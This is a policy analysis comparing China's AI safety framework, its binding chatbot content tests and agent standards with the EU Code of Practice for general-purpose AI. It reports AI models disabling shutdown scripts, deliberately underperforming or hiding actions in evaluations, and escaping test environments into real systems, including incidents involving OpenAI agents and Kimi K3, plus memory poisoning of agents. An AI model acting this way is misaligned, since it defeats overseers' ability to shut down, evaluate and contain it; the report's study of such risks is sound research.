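In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 describes AI as moving from "answering questions" to "executing tasks". It warns that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. TC260 calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. Version 1.0 had described this kind of danger as a future one.

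The section on model risks includes a new item on behaviour that departs from expectations. To complete a task, a model may obtain permissions and resources without authorisation or get round its safeguards. It may even deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside the item gives three examples from industry reports:

- After users told some models to shut down, the models altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.
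- Some models recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation.
- Models trying to raise their test scores broke out of an isolated environment and intruded into real systems outside it.

The framework names no company, but the last example resembles a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), a newspaper column, also mentions the self-acceleration warning alongside recent escapes of this kind.

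This is good evidence that overseers react to what AI systems do, which is one of the rivals to the ministerial explanation. Reports of models underperforming on purpose give a reason to expect an item about such behaviour, whereas the CAC's older duties give little. Loss of control also came last in 1.0, while models that deceive their evaluators appear on the second page of the risk chapter in 3.0, though this is partly due to the decision to start with the technology.

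Three topics received their own headings:

- **Agents.** The risks concern an agent's identity and permissions, its planning, the tools it calls on and its memory. An attacker might steal an agent's credentials, for instance, or plant false information in its memory that corrupts later decisions.
- **Embodied AI**, meaning robots and other AI systems that act through a physical body. The risks include misread surroundings, injuries, emotional manipulation, and failures that spread through a group of machines.
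- **Effects on cybersecurity.** AI lets people with little skill carry out complex attacks, and defences built on fixed rules may stop working. An agent with a legitimate task may also decide by itself to attack another system.

An appendix sets out a separate framework for managing the risks of agents. Wen explains the new headings by saying that agents' actions in virtual space now affect the physical world.

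The cybersecurity heading is harder to interpret than the item on deceptive models. Attack tools had improved, but network security is also the core of TC260's work, so either could explain the heading. National rivalry may have contributed too. On 13 September, the day before the release, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. TC260 makes the related but more neutral point that the uneven development of AI upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace.

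The same rivalry probably influenced the passage on safeguards. Version 2.0 had concentrated on the dangers of open models, but version 3.0 lists the faults of both open and closed ones. It says that people can remove an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. A closed model's safeguards are designed by the company alone, outsiders can hardly audit them, users cannot adjust them, and they are poor at distinguishing between situations. Hugging Face had complained of something similar in July, when it found restricted American models less useful for investigating the intrusion than GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model.

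### How the wording on content changed

Version 1.0 has the most openly political language. It refers to "ideological security" and covers "cognitive warfare", the use of AI to spread fake news, interfere in other countries' internal affairs and shape public values. It also covers "information cocoons", in which personalised services show people only what suits them.

Version 2.0 kept what Sheehan and Singer call an "unwavering focus" on information content and gave more attention to practical ways of tracing where content comes from. Hong told China Daily (2025) that it emphasises labels and traceability for AI-generated material and recommends tools for detecting deepfakes when governments publish information or courts collect evidence.

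Version 3.0 describes the risks from training data and user input differently from version 1.0. In 2024, TC260 wrote that false, biased or otherwise harmful training data could lead a model to produce "illegal, malicious, or extreme information". In 2026, it mentioned accuracy before legality, writing that such data affects the alignment of the model's values, makes its output less accurate and credible, and may even lead it to output illegal information. Version 3.0 also treats harmful input partly as a security problem, describing an attacker who inserts malicious instructions to get past the safeguards, whereas version 1.0 said that a user's harmful input might produce an illegal answer if safeguards were weak.

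Version 3.0 also uses "alignment" more broadly than most English-language research on misalignment does. For example, a chatbot that gives a forbidden answer because of bad training data has an alignment problem. A search for "alignment" to measure concern about misalignment would therefore also count some passages about content control.

The framework is a poor guide to how much the Chinese state cares about content. A table at the end of version 1.0 matches every risk with a countermeasure, but for content safety it points only to one general sentence about protecting a running model from interference so that its output stays reliable. When version 1.0 came out, the CAC already had binding rules on generative AI, and TC260 had written a standard for building a "clean" training dataset without politically sensitive material, as China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) points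 out. The drafters had little need to repeat in a voluntary document what companies already had to do and prove in mandatory content tests.

### Three risks and their countermeasures

A countermeasure is specific if an inspector visiting a company could tell whether it had complied. The framework's countermeasures for open-weight models, weapons knowledge and loss of control differ considerably in how specific they are.

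For open-weight models, version 2.0 proposes only that assessment of how flaws spread "should be strengthened". Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying. The proposal gives an inspector nothing to check, because it does not specify who should do the assessment, when, or what should happen to a model that fails. It also concerns defects that spread by accident, so it does little about criminals who deliberately retrain a model.

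The measure for weapons knowledge is more concrete: developers should keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. An inspector could at least examine the dataset, though someone would first have to decide which chemistry papers count as sensitive. Version 1.0 already contained almost the same sentence. The 2025 version expanded the description of the danger but kept this remedy, even though removing training data does not stop a model from looking up the same information while it answers. Version 1.0 also proposed tracing the end use of AI systems to prevent weapons manufacture, which could help, but it did not explain how to do this.

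The countermeasures for loss of control became more specific. Version 1.0 called for efficient emergency controls on AI in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure. Version 2.0 recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and its appendix adds that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. An inspector could check that a company has an emergency switch, but that wouldn't show that the switch works. Version 3.0's examples include models that disabled their shutdown scripts. A useful standard would therefore have to require a test in which the model has a reason and an opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

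### Foreign and domestic audiences

The framework's language on extreme risk could be diplomacy, with little effect on Chinese companies, if TC260 writes it mainly for foreigners. If TC260 writes for Chinese regulators and developers, the language may be an early version of requirements they will have to follow.

A fair amount of evidence supports the diplomatic reading. TC260 wrote version 1.0 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the foreign ministry had launched in October 2023. That version includes proposals for an AI institution within the United Nations framework, cooperation through the G20 and BRICS, and a possible safety alliance that would give developing countries more of a voice. All three versions have an official English translation. In July 2025, two months before version 2.0, China called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". MIRI's *Promising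 Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements.

State media have presented the document in the same way. The official newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* headlined its report on version 2.0 *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). In version 3.0, TC260 gives the World AI Cooperation Organization a role and wants a global framework with broad consensus "at an early date". In an interview in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, an official at the academy that helped draft the framework, stressed China's help for AI development in the Global South.

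Most of the evidence for the domestic reading comes from what happened after publication. China Media Project describes TC260's job as turning policies from the top into instructions that industry can follow. By October 2025, some of the standards TC260 had planned after version 1.0, those on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect. The place of release also suggests a home audience. Sheehan and Singer point out that China presented version 2.0 at its domestic Cybersecurity Week, although the UN General Assembly met a week later, and took a different AI initiative to the UN. TC260 released version 3.0 at the same event a year later, in Jinan.

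Chinese participants also discuss how to put version 3.0 into practice. Li described a system that combines company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same CNR report, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance said industry bodies could bring users and security companies together to write standards for their own members, and later national standards.

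Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 is written primarily for a domestic audience, and version 3.0 gives no strong reason to change that view. A translation and a chapter on cooperation take little effort, whereas standards require years of committee work and impose costs on Chinese companies. But the audience may differ between parts of the framework. The labelling provisions became standards within about a year, but the proposal for a safety alliance could not have become a standard and may be meant for readers abroad.

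### Whether the language on extreme risk changes practice

Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice. They also judge that its talk of safety had been mostly symbolic, although the technical detail in version 2.0 might be a sign of change. Even version 3.0 supports their judgement about development, since TC260 makes innovation and development the "first priority" a few paragraphs after the warning about self-acceleration.

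Other observers doubt that Chinese officials are as worried as the wording suggests. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 to slow frontier AI development worldwide, the analyst Lian Jye Su said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) contrasts that refusal with the release of version 3.0 in the same month.

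The refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government can take loss of control seriously and still distrust a proposal from its rival's leading company, especially one that might preserve the rival's lead. The difficulty of enforcement is a better reason for doubt. CSET's translators question whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a Chinese national standard with more force than the framework, while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. China also has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count that Thorbecke cites.

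Concern about loss of control has spread beyond TC260. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", and the principles of version 3.0 use nearly the same words. The emphasis cannot have started with the speech, because version 2.0 had made preventing loss of control a principle ten months earlier. The similar wording could still mean that the emphasis comes from Xi rather than the CAC.

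In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that, according to The Straits Times, turn the framework's principles into more specific rules. Developers must improve their ability to detect improper behaviour by an agent, intervene, block it and recover from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. This loss of control is a much smaller danger than an AI seizing power, and regulators can address it now.

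In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, behaviour close to what TC260 described a month later. Testing in China has not kept up with the risks the framework describes. In the CNR report, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC centre that helped draft version 3.0, said that China still urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. These problems are more familiar than that of a model hiding its abilities from its testers.

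## China's binding rules and tests for AI-generated content

China already routinely requires companies to test a chatbot before offering it to the public, to show that its answers contain little that the authorities prohibit. The CAC runs this system and also guides the voluntary framework, so comparing the two shows what the regulator enforces and what it only recommends.

### The 2023 measures and the filing system

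The legal basis is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC issued with six other regulators. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. That exemption makes sense if the danger lies in what people read, but less so for loss of control, because a model could break out of a test environment before its developer released it.

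Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. These duties depend on a service's possible influence on the public, not its model's capability, so they can apply to a modest chatbot with a large audience but not to a far stronger model inside a laboratory.

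China already had both the condition and the filing procedure. Providers of recommendation algorithms, such as those behind news feeds and short-video apps, have had to file on the same grounds since March 2022, as Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview. Chinese regulators extended a system for controlling online information to a new technology, as we would expect if a government's ministries explain which risks it prioritises.

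A provider applies through its local cyberspace office. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the technical document that first set out the test in detail, tells the provider to submit a safety assessment report with its application. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. If it does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance must sign the report.

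Companies that build a product on a model its developer has already filed can register with the local office, which is simpler than filing. By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, as MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported. Applications already online must display the name of their model and the filing or registration number.

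Providers' duties continue after filing. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, regulators can suspend the service.

### The 31 risks in the national standard

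The current test is in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It is based on TC260's 2024 document and took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, which take the test themselves, helped to draft the standard.

The "T" in the number means that the standard is recommended and not legally binding by itself. The filing system gives it force, since the standard's introduction lists filing, registration and testing as its purposes. A company could presumably meet the measures another way, but it would have to persuade officials that its method was as good.

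An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. A second appendix recommends how many test questions and banned keywords a provider should prepare for each risk. Multiplying those numbers by the number of risks gives the minimum for each group:

| Group | Risks | Minimum test questions | Minimum keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 900 |
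| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 | None |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers | 2 | 40 | None |
| Total | 31 | 1,130 | 2,500 |

The full question bank should have at least 2,000 questions and the keyword library at least 10,000 entries, so providers choose much of what goes into each.

Discrimination has the most entries, mainly because the drafters split it into narrow categories. Age, gender and occupation each have their own entry, while violence, obscenity and pornography share one. The keyword minimums are a better guide to emphasis. The minimum for each core-values risk is twice that for each kind of discrimination, and the other three groups have no minimum.

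The core-values group also covers more than political censorship. Three of its eight entries are plainly political: inciting subversion of the state, harming national security or the national image, and inciting separatism. The others cover terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false information, and anything else the law prohibits. This report counts all eight as content control, but many governments would see some of them as ordinary limits on harmful material.

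Commercial violations include copyright infringement and the disclosure of trade secrets, neither of which fits any of the four kinds of risk. The rights group covers privacy, reputation, the use of a person's likeness, and danger to physical or mental health, so it is closer to consumer harm.

None of the 31 entries mentions CBRN misuse or loss of control. A tester could still classify nerve agent recipes as a danger to national security or to someone's health, much as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology put hazardous chemicals under "content security". But a provider can meet every minimum in the standard without asking its model any questions about weapons.

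In one sentence of the 2024 document's general provisions, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that may deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. TC260 included no test for these dangers. The 2025 standard omits the sentence but keeps the 31 risks almost unchanged.

TC260's five groups match the five paragraphs of Article 4 of the 2023 measures, and much of the wording is the same. The omission of weapons from the list therefore began with the seven regulators that issued the measures, including the Ministry of Public Security, rather than with TC260.

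### How a chatbot passes or fails

The checks begin with the training data. A provider must sample each source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means material containing any of the first 29 risks. After filtering, assessors check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96% must be free of those risks. In an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, at least 98% must be free of them.

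The keyword library helps providers do this filtering and detect prohibited user input. Providers should update it at least once a week, presumably because new events and nicknames create new sensitive terms. They should update the question banks every month.

To test the model's answers, assessors draw 1,000 questions at random from the main bank and read the responses. They then repeat this with automated tools. Both times, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

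Assessors use two further banks of at least 500 questions each to test when the model refuses to answer. The first contains questions it should refuse, covering the core-values and discrimination risks. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. Assessors draw 300 questions from each bank, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first and at most 5% of those from the second.

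The table shows how an invented chatbot would score.

| Test | Result | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers, checked by hand | 938 acceptable (93.8%) | At least 90% | Pass |
| 1,000 answers, checked automatically | 915 acceptable (91.5%) | At least 90% | Pass |
| 300 questions it should refuse | 288 refused (96%) | At least 95% | Pass |
| 300 questions it should answer | 18 refused (6%) | At most 5% | Fail |

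The chatbot fails the output assessment because it has to meet every requirement, and it refused 18 legitimate questions when the limit was 15. Its developer can't simply make it refuse less often, because it would also fail if it answered four more of the questions it should refuse.

The limit on refusals means that a chatbot cannot pass by avoiding Chinese politics altogether. It has to answer questions about the political system, and its answers must be free of the listed risks.

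The percentages are less strict than they look, because they are averages over all the risks. Suppose that 50 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank concern inciting subversion. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and a model that got all of those wrong but everything else right would still score about 97.5%. The model might also pass the refusal test. If 20 of the 500 questions in that test's bank were about inciting subversion, a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and a model that answered those but refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96%. It would be unwise for a company to rely on this, because the measures prohibit the content whatever the model's average score.

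### Labels on AI-generated content

Labelling rules apply to content after it leaves the chatbot. The 2023 measures require providers to label generated images and video, following earlier rules on "deep synthesis", a Chinese legal term that includes deepfakes. In 2025 the authorities added Labelling Measures and a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025. The rules use labels that people can see or hear, as well as hidden labels in the file's metadata that platforms can detect.

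Labels protect people from fraud and deception, a form of consumer harm, and help the authorities trace rumours. Enforcement in early 2026 concentrated on false information. A February headline in Zhide law firm's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports a strict campaign by cyberspace authorities against false material spread without AI labels.

### Do binding rules show priorities better than guidance?

Binding rules require effort from officials and companies, so they should be better evidence of priorities than items in a voluntary framework. By that measure, the CAC clearly prioritises political and discriminatory content over weapons and loss of control, because it enforces detailed tests for the first two and only advises companies on the others. Even privacy, discrimination and effects on work have played only a supplementary role in China's binding rules, according to Sheehan and Singer.

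TC260's own guidance shows the same division. Its draft *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026) advises organisations to keep final control in human hands and to plan for one-click takeover and emergency shutdown. GB/T 45654 requires neither measure. For labelling, the draft refers readers to the mandatory standard.

The main reply is that standards take time. TC260 published a preliminary draft of the content test in October 2023, and the national standard took effect 25 months later. The first framework warned about weapons and loss of control in September 2024. At the same pace, binding tests for those risks would not have arrived until October 2026, so their absence today would be weak evidence of indifference.

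Labelling moved faster, since the planned standards were in force about a year after the framework appeared. But the drafters had much less to invent, because rules on deep synthesis had applied since January 2023 and TC260 had published a guide to labelling methods that year. Checking whether a video carries a label is also far easier than checking whether a model would resist being switched off.

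These delays reasonably explain why there is no loss-of-control test, but they explain the lack of a weapons test less well. TC260 named biological and chemical weapons more than a year before the authorities issued the final standard, and it could have recommended 20 questions on them, as it did for trade secrets. The 600 chemistry questions in DualChem show that such a test is feasible. Officials may control this risk through other laws or unpublished tests, but the public standard does not cover it separately.

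Binding rules are therefore better evidence of what the CAC considered urgent when it wrote them, though guidance may better predict what it will regulate next. A standard on AI agents offers the first good opportunity to check whether guidance does predict later regulation.

### The mandatory standard on agent security

On 27 June 2026, the Standardization Administration of China (2026) ordered work on 29 mandatory standards, mostly for machinery but including one called "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application". The CAC is in charge of this standard and has entrusted the work to TC260. China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and CNCERT/CC are drafting it. They have 18 months, so it should be ready around the end of 2027.

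News of the project spread in July. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese industrial security centre, called it the world's first mandatory standard on agent security. The official order gives only the title and administrative details, so readers have to guess the contents from related documents.

Those documents mostly concern cybersecurity. In late July, TC260 asked for comments on a draft standard for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. The draft covers identity authentication, access control and secure communication, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026). Earlier that month, TC260 issued guidelines for organisations that deploy agents. Digital Policy Alert's *China* classifies the guidelines as cybersecurity regulation.

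Huanqiu's *为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩?*, a commentary on the May 2026 agent policy, describes the worry in more practical terms, mentioning faulty automated trades, equipment that an agent schedules wrongly, and leaks of private data. It also warns that the wide use of agents such as OpenClaw has exposed the risk that instructions could induce an agent to launch a cyberattack. Agents' new abilities therefore seem to have prompted at least some of this work, although the CAC was already responsible for network security.

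Industrial policy may be another motive. The planning and industry ministries issued the May policy jointly with the CAC. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the authorities had blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus just over two weeks earlier, and infers that Beijing now regards agents as strategically sensitive.

The agent standard probably shows that binding requirements are extending beyond content, but it does not yet show that the CAC will regulate the framework's most extreme risks. Providers following GB/T 45654 already have to look for backdoors and guard against malicious inputs, so a standard about logins, permissions and secure connections would mainly extend existing security work to agents. That would fit the CAC's established mission almost as well as the content rules do.

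The published draft will be more informative than the title. Requiring human approval before an agent spends money or deletes files would address everyday failures. The rules would address much more than those if they also required a test of whether an agent shuts down when stopping conflicts with its task.

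## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet duties already in force under the AI Act. The Commission can fine a company that fails to assess whether its most advanced model would help someone make a weapon, but the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include its main safeguards against discrimination, do not apply until December 2027. In China, by contrast, companies must test what their chatbots say about politics, while the guidance on weapons and loss of control is voluntary.

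### What the Code adds to the AI Act

CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the AI Act, as a product-safety law, leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards written by European standards bodies. The Code fills the gap until those standards exist. According to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*, the Commission could have imposed common rules instead if the Code had come late or the AI Office had found it inadequate.

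Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs. A company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to providers of general-purpose models of any size, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, because the model reaches so many people or could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Most of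 the later dispute about the Code was about how these two conditions relate to each other.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, for example because it has many users. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models covered. They asked the Commission to update the computing threshold, warning that hundreds of models might pass it within a few years.

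The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Microsoft also signed, but Meta refused.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to investigate and fine providers took effect only on 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

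The AI Office planned to use these powers sparingly. Shortly before the powers took effect, the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* described "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the first tool the office would use. The office had been holding these dialogues for a year and expected to hold more, and it could turn to its formal powers if they failed. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quoted a Commission official promising "constructive dialogue".

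The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, was not reassured. It complained in the same article that Europe had stayed silent about the first autonomous intrusion on record, apparently meaning the July break-in at Hugging Face. The criticism may be a little unfair, because the office could not yet issue orders and what companies tell it is confidential. But that confidentiality also makes it much harder for outsiders to see which risks the office raises with companies than which powers it has.

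Staffing may limit enforcement as much as the law does. In 2025 the drafters wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They recommended Britain's AI Security Institute as the model for recruiting.

### How a signatory assesses its model

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* sets out the procedure. Suppose a company is about to release a model that is unusually good at biology.

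The company first identifies the risks. Four are compulsory, and it must also list other risks the model could create and decide which are systemic. For each risk it keeps, it writes scenarios, such as a person with no laboratory training using the model to produce a toxin.

The company then analyses each risk. It gathers outside information, such as past incidents and expert opinion, and tests the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art. It uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, either as a probability or as a rating such as "moderate". The analysis continues after release. The company must then also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed.

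Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, using tiers it defined in advance. Each tier must describe a measurable level of capability, and at least one must be a level the model has not yet reached. The company might set one tier at explaining textbook biology and the next at guiding a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed some of the model's abilities or users get round the safeguards.

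If the risk is not acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, strengthen its safeguards or its protection against theft, and assess the risk again. According to CSET's summary, the company repeats this process until every identified risk is acceptable.

Under the Code, each company chooses its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable, so there is no common threshold. Two signatories could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions about whether the risk is acceptable, provided each could justify its decision to the AI Office. China's content standard, by contrast, requires every chatbot to give at least 90% acceptable answers.

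The justification goes into a Model Report, which the office should normally receive by the time the model goes on the market. The company must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a stronger model is about to replace them. It also has to report serious incidents within these deadlines:

| Incident involving the model | Initial report due within |
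|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines probably reflect how fast the damage can spread. They are not a ranking of risks, since the deadline for a cybersecurity breach is shorter than the one for a death.

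### The four compulsory risks and the wider list

| Risk | What signatories must assess | Kind of risk in this comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Whether the model makes attacks or accidents with these weapons and materials easier or worse | Mostly misuse |
| Loss of control | Whether people could become unable to direct, modify or shut down the model reliably | Misalignment |
| Cyber offence | Whether the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks | Misuse |
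| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model enables the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, in large populations or among powerful decision-makers | Misuse, misalignment or consumer harm, depending on the cause |

The wider list has five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues give many examples, including mental health, privacy, discrimination, the environment, concentration of power, and false or hateful content. The example of false or hateful content is the closest the chapter comes to content control, and the chapter has nothing like the Chinese list of forbidden political answers.

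Signatories must consider these wider risks but can conclude that a particular one is not systemic, which they cannot do for the four specified risks. They must also define capability tiers for those four, but can use different criteria for other risks if tiers do not suit them.

The biggest obstacle for a wider risk is the requirement that it be specific to high-impact capabilities. For example, a companion chatbot might leave lonely people dependent on it. The provider has to consider this risk because "public mental health" is on the list. But an old, cheap model can also foster dependence, so the provider could argue that the risk does not come from frontier capabilities. Consumer harms will often face this objection, because most of them do not require a very capable model.

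Judged by the duties it imposes, the Code gives misuse and misalignment much higher priority than most consumer harm. This is evidence against the ministerial explanation, which predicted a focus on consumer harm, but its strength depends on how the Code's list of risks was drawn up.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The drafters published three drafts before the final text, and the list of compulsory risks became shorter twice.

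| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Other risks to fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Signatories may add them |
| December 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight | Signatories must consider them |
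| March 2025 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Optional |
| July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must consider them, now including discrimination |

The European Commission's first draft listed automated AI research as a separate risk because it could speed up AI development unpredictably. A month later, the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) merged it into loss of oversight. The second draft also gave criteria for choosing risks, including that international frameworks should recognise the risk and that there should be some way to assess it at the level of the company that makes the model. Large-scale discrimination stayed on the list under those criteria.

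It became optional in March 2025, along with privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) called the breadth of the optional list shocking. Two of them belonged to the working group in the drafting process, and the third had helped write the AI Act as a parliamentary adviser.

Criticism from rights groups had started earlier. The European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT Europe) told the drafters that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over documented harm to people's rights (CDT, 2024). After the March draft, CDT Europe signed *Civil society's urgent warning* (CDT, 2025) with the Ada Lovelace Institute, the children's charity 5Rights and others.

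The objection with the most political weight came from people who had negotiated the Act. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025), they told the responsible commissioner that making it voluntary to address rights risks "was never the intention". On their reading, a model can fall under the systemic-risk rules because of its high capability, and its provider must then deal with all the serious risks it poses to society, including those that weaker models also pose.

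On the other side, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) objected to two of the four risk categories that the drafters had kept, so not everyone accepted even those four as a minimum.

The drafters answered that they read the Act as covering only risks that come from high-impact capabilities, and that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". According to the civil society letter, supporters of the draft also argued that rights risks arise more clearly in finished products than in models, and that compliance would be easier if the Code resembled the safety frameworks many companies already used.

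On the first argument, the Act's wording favours the drafters. The definition begins by requiring that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the negotiators' letter omits this requirement when it quotes the list of harms that follows. But this does not justify leaving out discrimination, because the same definition names fundamental rights and the Act's explanatory recitals name bias and discrimination. Discrimination may even be specific to high-impact capabilities, as the drafters require. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research in which larger models showed more prejudice against speakers of African-American English, although they processed the dialect better.

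The drafters made a partial concession in the final text. They put discrimination and the other rights risks back among the risks that signatories must consider, but made the link to high-impact capabilities an essential characteristic of any systemic risk. They also asked the Commission to state publicly that it would enforce the duties on that basis.

### Whether other rules cover the missing harms

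The argument that other laws deal better with rights risks implies a division of labour. Model makers would handle dangers that only the strongest models create, and the companies that turn models into products would handle harm to the people who use those products. This has some logic, because a biased model does far more damage ranking job applicants than writing poems, and the company selling a recruitment tool knows it will be used to rank applicants.

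The Act applies most rights and consumer protections to the finished system. It bans some practices, and makers of high-risk systems must manage risks to fundamental rights and check their data for bias. Since August 2026 the Act has also required labels on certain AI-generated material. The Commission says in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that these measures are meant to reduce deception and manipulation.

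CDT tested the claim against each law and found gaps. In the recruitment example, the toolmaker only has to deal with risks it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving users adequate technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, redesigning the tool may not remove it. Only the model's developer can clean the training data, and under the draft Code the toolmaker would get little information about how the model was trained. The bias rules do not apply to an ordinary chatbot that does not count as high-risk.

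The other laws cover less than the drafters' answer suggests:

- The General Data Protection Regulation protects privacy, but whether it applies to a trained model has to be settled case by case.
- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess risks to rights.

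Later amendments to the AI Act ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the copy of the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that lists the next steps. Two of the harms that most angered critics of the March draft are therefore covered by a firmer rule than the Code would have provided. But the same amendments postponed the high-risk rules, the part of the Act meant to deal with discrimination, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

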